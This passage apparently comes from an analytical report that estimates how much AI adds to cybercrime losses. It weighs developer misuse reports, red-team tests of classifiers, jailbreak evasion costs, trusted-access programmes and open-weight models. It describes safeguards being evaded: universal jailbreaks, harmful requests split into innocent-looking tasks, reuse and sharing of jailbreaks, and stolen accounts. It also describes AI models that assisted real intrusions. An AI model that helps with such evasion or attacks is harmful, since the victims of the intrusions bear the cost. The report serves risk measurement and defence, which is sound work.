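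Speed can also affect the chance of success. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Defenders who check their alerts once a day would have missed the whole attack. In the example, faster attacks would raise the 40% chance that an attacker finishes before anyone intervenes.

The data are weakest on losses. Anthropic mostly describes how much data the attackers took, such as more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Converting this to dollars requires further assumptions about fraud, response costs and lawsuits. The number of victims is also ambiguous when attackers go through a supplier. For example, one break-in at a software provider exposed the data of about 200 of its customers. An analyst can count this as one success with a very large loss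 or as 200 successes with smaller losses, but raising both the number of successes and the loss per success would count the same harm twice.

Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of carrying out an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were once not worth the effort become profitable. If so, AI could raise the total loss while lowering the average loss per successful attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 successful attacks cause losses of $1m each, and AI adds 50 that cause losses of $0.2m each. The total rises from $100m to $110m, but the average falls to about $0.73m, so an analyst who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking.

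### What other developers have seen

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the best-known case from outside Anthropic. Criminals had a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's developers, and they planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but it also required a valid username and password. Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI to find and exploit the flaw, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not believe they used its own model, Gemini.

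Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered it too. The case shows that AI can give criminals a new way to break into systems, but no loss from it has been confirmed. The evidence that the criminals used AI was also unusually easy to remove, since more careful ones could have deleted the explanations.

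OpenAI's reports are less useful for estimating the risk of intrusions. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mainly about scams and covert influence campaigns, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers only influence campaigns. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so attackers may still have used its models to break into networks. Its earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic similarly found in 2026 that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique, but it considered the savings in labour large enough to change who could carry out such attacks. Both accounts point more clearly to a rise in frequency than to a new type of attack.

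In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to servers that delivered malware. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July 2026. That report makes the attack more credible, but the estimate of how much of it Claude carried out still depends on Anthropic's records.

### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show whether misuse is becoming more common or more serious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looked for trends in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed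 or potential impact. The researchers used it to class each account as low, medium, high or critical.

The share of accounts classed as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which is a large part of what the AISI ranges test.

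Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score instead of multiplying them as FAIR does, so someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a noticeable score. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the scores don't estimate risk in FAIR's sense, and a rise in them can't be converted into a rise in successful attacks.

Better detection might also explain some of the change, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If the mix of misusers stayed the same all year but Anthropic became better at finding the more dangerous ones, its chance of catching them, relative to low-risk users, would have to rise about 2.6-fold to increase their share of those caught from 33% to 56%. That is a large improvement for six months, so better detection probably does not explain the whole rise, but Anthropic was developing new detection methods during that period.

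The 832 accounts are also only a subset of those Anthropic banned for such activity, chosen because there was enough detail to classify them. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a changing mix within a selected group can't establish this. Estimating threat event frequency would require the number of attacks these users made, including those Anthropic never discovered.

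### Losses, claims and exploitation times

Population data cover far more attacks than the developers' case files, but each of the four main kinds has its own weaknesses as a measure of AI's effect.

Totals for reported cybercrime losses come from victims' complaints to the authorities. They usually include investment fraud and other scams that don't involve breaking into a network, so a rise may have nothing to do with hacking. A few very large losses can also change a year's total. Some complaints mention AI, but victims are much more likely to notice a cloned voice on the phone than AI-written code on a server.

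Ransomware counts often come from the websites where gangs list victims who have not paid. Victims who pay quickly may never appear, and gangs sometimes exaggerate. A count limited to encrypted systems would also have missed all 17 organisations in the 2025 extortion campaign, which involved no encryption.

Insurance claims are especially useful because insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate claims per insured firm and separate a rise in attacks from a rise in customers. They also know how much they paid. But insured firms are not typical, because insurers often require certain defences before selling a policy. Claims also record losses, so they mostly omit unsuccessful attempts, and the claims rate combines threat event frequency with vulnerability.

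The time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation is closer to what AI might change directly. A model that can write an exploit in hours should shorten this time. However, better monitoring also makes the first exploitation appear earlier, and the average leaves out flaws with no known exploitation. The effect on losses depends on how quickly firms install updates. If a firm always takes 20 days, a drop in the time attackers need from 60 days to 30 leaves it as safe from that flaw as before, but a drop to 10 exposes it for ten days.

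None of these measures isolates AI's share, because they record what happened to the victim and not how the attacker used AI. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes some of the results from Anthropic's banned accounts alongside its data on victims. But to find AI's share, someone would still have to match accounts to breaches and then work out which of those breaches would have happened without AI.

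### The missing comparison

That last step is the hardest, because even a perfect record of which attackers used AI would give only the number of AI-assisted attacks. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts. If they now use AI for every attack, all their attacks are AI-assisted, but AI added only the ones they could not or would not have carried out without it.

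The table shows how little the number of attacks says about this. All the figures are invented.

| Successful attacks last year | This year, with AI | This year, if AI did not exist | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the first two rows attacks double, but AI caused half of the increase in one and none of it in the other. The rest might come from new criminal groups or from a flaw in widely used software. In the last row the count is flat because better defences would have halved the number of successful attacks, but AI caused enough additional ones to offset the reduction. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that AI had no effect, although it caused half of that year's attacks. Nobody can observe the third column, so it has to be estimated.

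A researcher could compare attacks that AI helps a great deal with attacks that it barely helps, before and after the release of a new model. This works only if both kinds would have followed the same trend without the new model. If attackers switched from the second kind to the first, the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

The records used for such an estimate are also biased. Each developer sees only its own users, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Developers also cannot see people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Some attackers use stolen accounts, as one hacktivist campaign did for a month, so their activity appears to come from legitimate customers.

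Detected attackers are also likely to be the careless ones. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed a server address and several access tokens, and GTG-1002's sustained activity attracted attention. The detected cases don't show whether quieter attackers are more skilled and cause greater losses, or simply use AI less.

Under-reporting by victims lowers the totals, but a change in the reporting rate can be more misleading than a low rate. If the share of victims who report an attack rises from 20% to 30%, perhaps because of a new law, the number of reported attacks rises by half even if the number of actual attacks stays the same.

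These biases mostly hide attacks, but developers publish their most striking cases, which exaggerates the typical uplift. The attackers also faced safeguards, and none of the intrusion cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Like the RAND trial, field data therefore describe AI with restrictions.

### Attempts in the example

The field evidence supports the view that AI saves attackers labour, and some of them will probably use the time to attack more often. It does not support any particular number. For the running example, suppose that unrestricted AI raises the attempts per group from 20 to 25 a year. This figure is invented, like the others. The number of groups stays at 100 and the loss per success at $1m, because the records give no reliable basis for changing either. With the 8% chance of success from the previous step, the expected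 loss is:

100 groups × 25 attempts × 8% × $1m = $200m a year

The baseline is $100m, so the AI-added risk is also $100m. The higher chance of success would add $60m on its own, and the extra attempts would add $25m on their own. The remaining $15m arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

The AI-added risk depends heavily on the number of attempts. It would be $60m if AI left that number at 20, and $220m if AI doubled it to 40. The published records do not rule out either case.

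## How much misuse do refusals and classifiers prevent?

AI developers mainly try to keep a model from helping with attacks by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers alongside it. They often report a block rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the safeguards stopped. A risk estimate instead needs the share of the AI-added loss that the safeguards prevent. In the running example, unrestricted AI adds an invented $100m a year to the baseline, so safeguards that prevented half of that would save $50m a year.

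### Why a block rate is not a risk reduction

Block rates for cyber requests can be very high. The security news site SC Media reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests that included no specific attempts to evade them. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade the safeguards and found a handful of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting help from a model that its safeguards should block. Only the red-teaming result helps to predict what a determined attacker could do.

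Attackers can try again after being blocked. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of tries and each try is independent. After 100 tries, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the classifier stops 99.9% instead, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries for the same chance. Whether needing 1,000 tries is a serious obstacle depends on how long each one takes and whether the developer bans the account along the way. A program that sends one request per second would take about 17 minutes.

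Repeated attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These tests, run on a platform built by the security firm Gray Swan, probably measured whether an outsider could hijack someone else's AI agent, so they are only an analogy for misuse by the model's own user. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, presumably because some targets almost never give way, however often the attacker tries. Protection against repeated attempts is therefore weaker than the block rate for single attempts suggests, but stronger than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

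Attackers can also change what they ask. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that models trained to refuse direct harmful requests may still comply when someone rephrases the request, breaks it into steps or puts it in a different context. The operators of GTG-1002 did this in 2025, when they gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A block rate measured on openly harmful requests doesn't measure how often safeguards stop such tasks. AISI found that models answered even some openly malicious requests without any jailbreak.

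Even a successful block may leave the attacker with some help. When the classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This reduces the help available, but Opus 4.8 is still well above the baseline, which assumes no useful help from AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, completed 24.4% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks, compared with 47.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so an attacker would not get all of that help.

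### Measuring evasion cost

Evasion effort is the time, money and skill an attacker needs to get harmful help despite the safeguards. It is a more useful measure than a block rate because attackers can weigh it against what they expect to gain, and some will decide the attack isn't worth it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could measure evasion effort and convert it into a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the first paper's co-authors work, explains that the purpose is to let developers set thresholds for safeguard tests and base release decisions on them.

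The developer and the harm in the safety case are hypothetical. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of the harmful requests a novice would need to make to cause the harm. If the experts leave out the requests that the safeguards handle worst, every later step will make the safeguards look better than they are.

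A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may use any wording, take the requests in any order, and use other AI models or methods for sale on black markets. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, and plots each member's fulfilled requests against time spent. The members should be more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources. They should also be paid more when they succeed and own no shares in the developer, since people who profit from a release have a reason to hold back. The developer doesn't ban their accounts during the test, but counts the time they would have lost to each ban as time spent.

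The developer combines these curves and extends them to estimate how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any given number of requests. Clymer and colleagues then feed this into what they call an uplift model. It needs five further estimates, the first three of which come from experts alone:

- the number of attempts per year, *a*
- the damage from each success, *D*
- the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, *f(t)*
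- the chance of success after a given time, *p(t)*, both without AI and with unrestricted AI
- the number of requests that an attacker with unrestricted AI makes per week, *Q*

The chance of success with safeguarded AI follows from the other inputs. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker makes the same requests in the same order as with unrestricted AI but also has to spend time evading the safeguards. If *E(r)* is the evasion time for *r* requests, then:

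*p*(safeguarded AI, after *r/Q* + *E(r)* weeks) = *p*(unrestricted AI, after *r/Q* weeks)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs 40 requests and an attacker with unrestricted AI makes 20 a week, so the attack takes two weeks. If evading the safeguards for those 40 requests takes another two weeks, an attacker with safeguarded AI needs four weeks to reach the same chance of success.

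The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the chance of success, averaged over all the attackers:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p(t)* *f(t)* d*t*

These are FAIR's threat event frequency, loss magnitude and vulnerability, in that order. The developer calculates the risk without AI, with unrestricted AI and with safeguarded AI, using a different curve *p(t)* each time. (The published formula for the risk without AI contains the curve for unrestricted AI, which must be a misprint.) The share of AI-added risk that the safeguards prevent is:

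(risk with unrestricted AI − risk with safeguarded AI) ÷ (risk with unrestricted AI − risk without AI)

The number of attempts and the damage cancel out, so the share depends only on how long attacks take and how long attackers are willing to spend on them.

### A worked case with 1,000 attackers

Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. All of them will spend at least two weeks on it, 370 will spend at least four weeks and 100 will spend at least eight. The attack takes eight weeks without AI, two weeks with unrestricted AI and four weeks with safeguarded AI. For simplicity, everyone who spends the required time succeeds and everyone else fails. All these numbers are invented.

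| Help available | Weeks needed | Attackers who succeed | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| Unrestricted AI | 2 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Safeguarded AI | 4 | 370 | 270 |

Unrestricted AI adds 900 successful attackers and safeguarded AI adds 270, so the safeguards prevent 630 of the 900, or 70%. All 630 could have evaded the safeguards, but they were not willing to spend another two weeks.

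Safeguards that take two weeks to evade could prevent much more or much less, depending on how many people are willing to spend four weeks on an attack. If 700 people were willing instead of 370, the safeguards would stop only 300 of the 900 added attackers, or 33%. If evasion took one week and 600 people were willing to spend three weeks on an attack, the safeguards would stop 400, or 44%. If evasion took six weeks, an attack with safeguarded AI would take as long as one without AI. The safeguards would then remove all the AI-added risk, and making evasion take even longer would prevent nothing more.

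How long different attackers would keep trying therefore matters as much as the red team's results, and is much harder to measure. A developer can pay people to test a classifier for a month, but it can't easily find out how many would-be attackers would have given up after three weeks, because most of them leave no record. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert surveys to estimate this. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend choosing assumptions that overstate the risk, but warn that overstating it too much will cause false alarms.

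### What tests of cyber classifiers have found

AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, after six hours of work. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that OpenAI supplied the requests, and that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure may therefore not apply to the safeguards released to the public.

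Outside testers hired by Anthropic had much less success with its 2026 models. The table combines AISI's result with those in SC Media's article and Anthropic's two system cards.

| Model | Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, worked on all the cyber requests |
| Claude Fable 5 | Red-teamers | More than 1,000 hours | A handful of jailbreaks |
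| Claude Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | One task completed, no new universal jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours | No task completed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan (automated) | 150 attempts per task | No task completed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
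| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan (automated) | 200 questions | Useful answers to 2 |

Fable 5.1's classifiers also got the maximum score on Anthropic's own set of harmful cyber requests. That test can't measure further improvement, so the results of attempts to break the safeguards are more informative. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

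Trajectory Labs obtained a working exploit in four of its sessions with Fable 5.1, each time with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, the testers could have achieved these four successes anyway, and a model of uplift should exclude them. Running the less capable model alone on the same tasks would test this expectation.

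AISI's result and Anthropic's are not directly comparable because the testers, tasks and definitions of success all differed. AISI looked for one method that worked on everything, while Trajectory Labs had to produce complete exploits for publicly known software flaws. The testers' skill could also explain some of the difference between six hours and 74 hours.

OpenAI has also reported progress since GPT-5.5, describing GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol based on its own tests and on internal and external red-teaming. An uplift model can't use this ranking, however, because the calculation requires a time as input.

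The clearest published evidence that safeguards can become harder to evade comes from biology rather than cyber. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. However, biology is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily elsewhere. AISI says this is partly because developers can defend a category more easily when it has few harmless uses. Hacking techniques have many, because defenders use them too. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so cyber safeguards will not improve automatically as models do, but will depend on how much work developers put into them.

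The worked case assumed that evasion takes two weeks, or about 80 working hours. That may be a reasonable guess for the best-protected models, since Trajectory Labs spent roughly that long on Fable 5.1 without getting an exploit from that model alone. But AISI needed only about six hours to evade GPT-5.5's safeguards, and adding six hours to an attack that already takes 80 would probably discourage very few people.

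Even for Fable 5.1, the evidence for an evasion time of two weeks is weak. If testers found a working method every 25 hours on average, at random, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 74 hours. The true evasion time could therefore be about three working days. Gray Swan's automated test is similarly inconclusive. It got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and to two of 100 dual-use questions, which can serve attack or defence. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% on harmful questions.

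### Why cybercrime fits the model poorly

Clymer and colleagues assume that each novice attacker makes one long attempt at a rare and very large harm, and parts of their argument still refer to the development of pathogens. A criminal group instead makes many smaller attacks. It can reuse a working jailbreak, sell it to other groups and spread its cost over attacks on many victims.

How much time a group saves through reuse depends on the kind of jailbreak. Suppose again that an attack needs 40 answers and evading the safeguards for all 40 takes 80 hours. A universal jailbreak might take 80 hours to find and then work on every request. Without one, the attacker might have to spend two hours on each answer. A novice who attacks once spends 80 hours either way, but ten attacks would take 80 hours with a universal jailbreak and 800 without one. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the tests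 of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 may therefore matter more for estimating cybercrime than the number of requests the classifiers blocked.

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, each of the 100 groups makes 25 attempts a year with unrestricted AI. If a group works 50 weeks a year on one attempt at a time, each attempt takes two weeks. If finding a universal jailbreak also takes two weeks, and the group does nothing else during that time, it makes one fewer attempt for each search. At an 8% chance of success and $1m per success, one search by each of the 100 groups prevents $8m of losses. The effect over a year depends on how often the developer blocks the jailbreak that groups are using.

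| Each group needs a new jailbreak | Attempts per group | Expected yearly loss | Share of AI-added loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no safeguards) | 25 | $200m | 0% |
| Once a year | 24 | $192m | 8% |
| Every three months | 21 | $168m | 32% |
| Every month | 13 | $104m | 96% |

Evasion takes two weeks in each of the last three rows, as in the case of the 1,000 attackers, where the safeguards prevented 70% of the added harm. For repeat attackers, how long a method keeps working matters most. In the last row, the groups spend almost half the year looking for jailbreaks and gain so little from AI that many would probably stop using it.

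The safeguards prevent much less if groups share their jailbreaks. If the 100 groups form circles of ten, and one group in each circle searches for all of them, the average group loses only a tenth of an attempt per search. Needing a new jailbreak every month then prevents about 10% of the AI-added loss, instead of 96%. But the more people know about a jailbreak, the sooner the developer is likely to hear of it. The hypothetical developer in the safety case pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets and retrains its models on them every 24 hours. However, it buys only those that a novice could afford. It would not buy a $100,000 jailbreak, which is out of reach for a novice with less than $30,000 but not for a successful ransomware gang.

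Developers do close known gaps. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* reports that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model, then brought it back with a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method. This block rate for one method suggests that anyone relying on it would have to find another, but it doesn't show how long that would take. Anthropic has also started a programme through which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5.

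Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it has proposed one. IT Brief New Zealand describes a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based on how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily an attacker can put it to use, and how easily attackers can find it. These four measures are fairly close to what an uplift model of cybercrime would need. A jailbreak that works on many tasks spreads the effort behind it over many attacks, and one that is easy to find saves most attackers the search. The severity levels are not expressed in hours, so an analyst would have to estimate the hours separately.

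Cyberattacks can also be too fast for the response that the safety case relies on. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches the limit. To test this deadline, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need a long time to finish their attempts. An intruder who takes over a company's cloud systems in three hours, as one did in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, would finish long before the developer responded. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and leave fast attacks as an open problem.

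Writing a representative set of requests is also harder for cyberattacks, because there are so many ways to attack a network. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get help with, such as malware that closely resembles ordinary software. If the red team can't get help even with those, it probably can't get help with the rest. Bad answers also delay cyberattackers much less than novices in biology. An attacker can run code within seconds and see whether it works, while a novice in a laboratory may not discover for weeks that an answer was wrong.

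Assuming that attackers are novices also affects the estimated loss. Experienced criminals probably need less time than novices to evade the same classifier, and they cause more damage. In the first section's invented example, 90 weak groups caused 18% of the loss and 10 strong groups caused 82%. Suppose the AI-added loss is split the same way, and safeguards prevent 90% of the weak groups' share and 20% of the strong groups' share. The safeguards would then prevent only about 33% of the AI-added loss, even though they would stop most of the help to 90 of the 100 groups.

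Criminals may also be more persistent than the novices, because they expect to be paid. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around its safeguards. A group hoping for a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars can justify weeks of work on a jailbreak, particularly if the jailbreak is reusable.

The uplift model used by Clymer and colleagues may understate the benefit of safeguards. It holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who would start attacking only because AI made it easy. RAND's trial suggested that AI might draw in such people, and an early refusal might be enough to deter those with little commitment. If so, refusals and classifiers would also lower the threat event frequency.

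### The value used in the running example

For the running example, suppose that refusals and classifiers prevent 70% of the AI-added loss, the same share as in the case of the 1,000 attackers. This figure is invented, like the others. The AI-added loss falls from $100m to $30m a year, and the total expected loss falls from $200m to $130m:

$100m baseline + (100% − 70%) × $100m = $130m a year

The calculation treats everyone who gives up on the protected model as if they had no other AI to use, although some would switch to another model.

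Preventing 70% for the 100 criminal groups would be demanding, because each group would have to find a new jailbreak about nine times a year, spending two weeks on each search and getting no help from the other groups. The tests of Fable 5.1 make a two-week search conceivable, but nobody has published how long a jailbreak stays useful to criminals. An analyst should therefore treat 70% as one value within a very wide range. With the same two-week search, the share prevented was 8% when a jailbreak lasted a year and 96% when it lasted a month.

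## How much does restricting access help when attackers can use other models?

A developer can limit a model, or its strongest hacking abilities, to vetted users instead of blocking harmful requests one at a time. This prevents losses only while attackers have no other model about as good. The amount it prevents depends on how many attackers get past the vetting and how quickly other models catch up.

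### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's access tiers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted all of these organisations to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar, and promised up to $100m in usage credits.

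About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing in June, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a strategy the leading developers now share.

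Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest public and restricted versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as "the same underlying model". An attacker who evades Fable's classifiers can therefore use the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Mythos Preview had no public version to jailbreak, so its restriction did not depend on classifiers in this way. The restriction on Mythos 5.2 can be only as strong as Fable's classifiers, so an estimate that credited both safeguards in full would count part of the benefit twice.

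Since 6 October, security professionals have applied for one of three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming software flaws | No default limit |
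| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration number and declare that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, they also need evidence of genuine testing work, such as professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which probably leaves little time to check more than identity, and an identity check does not show what someone intends to do.

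People outside these tiers can still do a lot of security work. SecurityWeek reports that the public version of Claude Opus 5 will search source code for flaws, but its classifiers block it from scanning compiled programs, doing penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission) and writing exploits.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check for individuals includes a government ID. Companies describe their intended use and make formal declarations under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*.

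The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan and log in with a physical security key. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra has the same standard safeguards for them as for the public. Only Red members get fewer refusals from Astra. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red access, separate approval and a network address that OpenAI has listed in advance.

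The system can block or slow down even approved users' requests, or pass them to another model, when they look high-risk, go beyond ordinary defensive work or are too ambiguous. OpenAI is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue members too, so many more people may soon have access to its cyber functions.

### What a restriction changes

Attackers who can't get a restricted model may keep attacking as they would have if it didn't exist, so the restriction reduces the number of attacks that benefit from the model's uplift, but not necessarily the total number of attacks.

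In the running example, whose figures are all invented, each of the 100 groups causes $1m of damage a year without AI and $2m with unrestricted AI. Suppose that a restriction keeps out 90 groups, which have no other useful AI, and that the other ten still get access. Those ten make 250 attempts, of which 8% succeed, and the 90 make 1,800 attempts, of which 5% succeed. Together, the 100 groups succeed 110 times and cause $110m of damage, compared with $200m if they all had access. The number of attempts falls from 2,500 to 2,050, and the average chance of success falls from 8% to about 5.4% because most attempts are now made without AI.

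The result depends on which ten groups get access. In the version of the example with weak and strong groups, the ten strong ones caused 82% of the loss. If the AI-added loss splits the same way and the ten strong groups are the ones that get access, the restriction prevents only $18m of the added loss instead of $90m. This outcome is plausible because groups that are good at breaking into companies should also be good at stealing accounts.

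### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

There is little public evidence on how often attackers gain access to restricted models. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, carries a headline that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos. A headline is weak evidence, and this one doesn't establish that anyone used the model in an attack. The theft of ordinary accounts is better documented. For example, the hacktivist campaign used stolen accounts for a month.

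Vetting can also fail without theft. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. It has not said whether anyone who should have failed verification gained access because of the fault.

The access rules are partly designed to limit theft. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes programs use to log in, at least every seven days. A stolen key works for a week at most, unless the thief can also steal its replacement. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in this tier. OpenAI's physical keys make a stolen password much less useful.

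These rules do little to stop insiders, who already have valid logins. The two higher Anthropic tiers require background checks, but Anthropic relies on each organisation to declare that it carries them out. Anthropic also prohibits members from serving customers through the programme without separate approval, and can remove those who do. Its cap on users makes large-scale resale harder. By default, it keeps usage data for Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse.

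When many organisations have access, a leak is likely even if each one is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 organisations each have an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 87%. One leak would not necessarily give all 100 criminal groups access, though, and an organisation that resold access to many of them would be easier to detect.

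### How far behind are open-weight models?

A group that Anthropic and OpenAI both turn away can download an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that on cyber tasks the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared their results with those of older closed models.

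The first comparison used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

The second comparison used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber tasks. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4-Pro.

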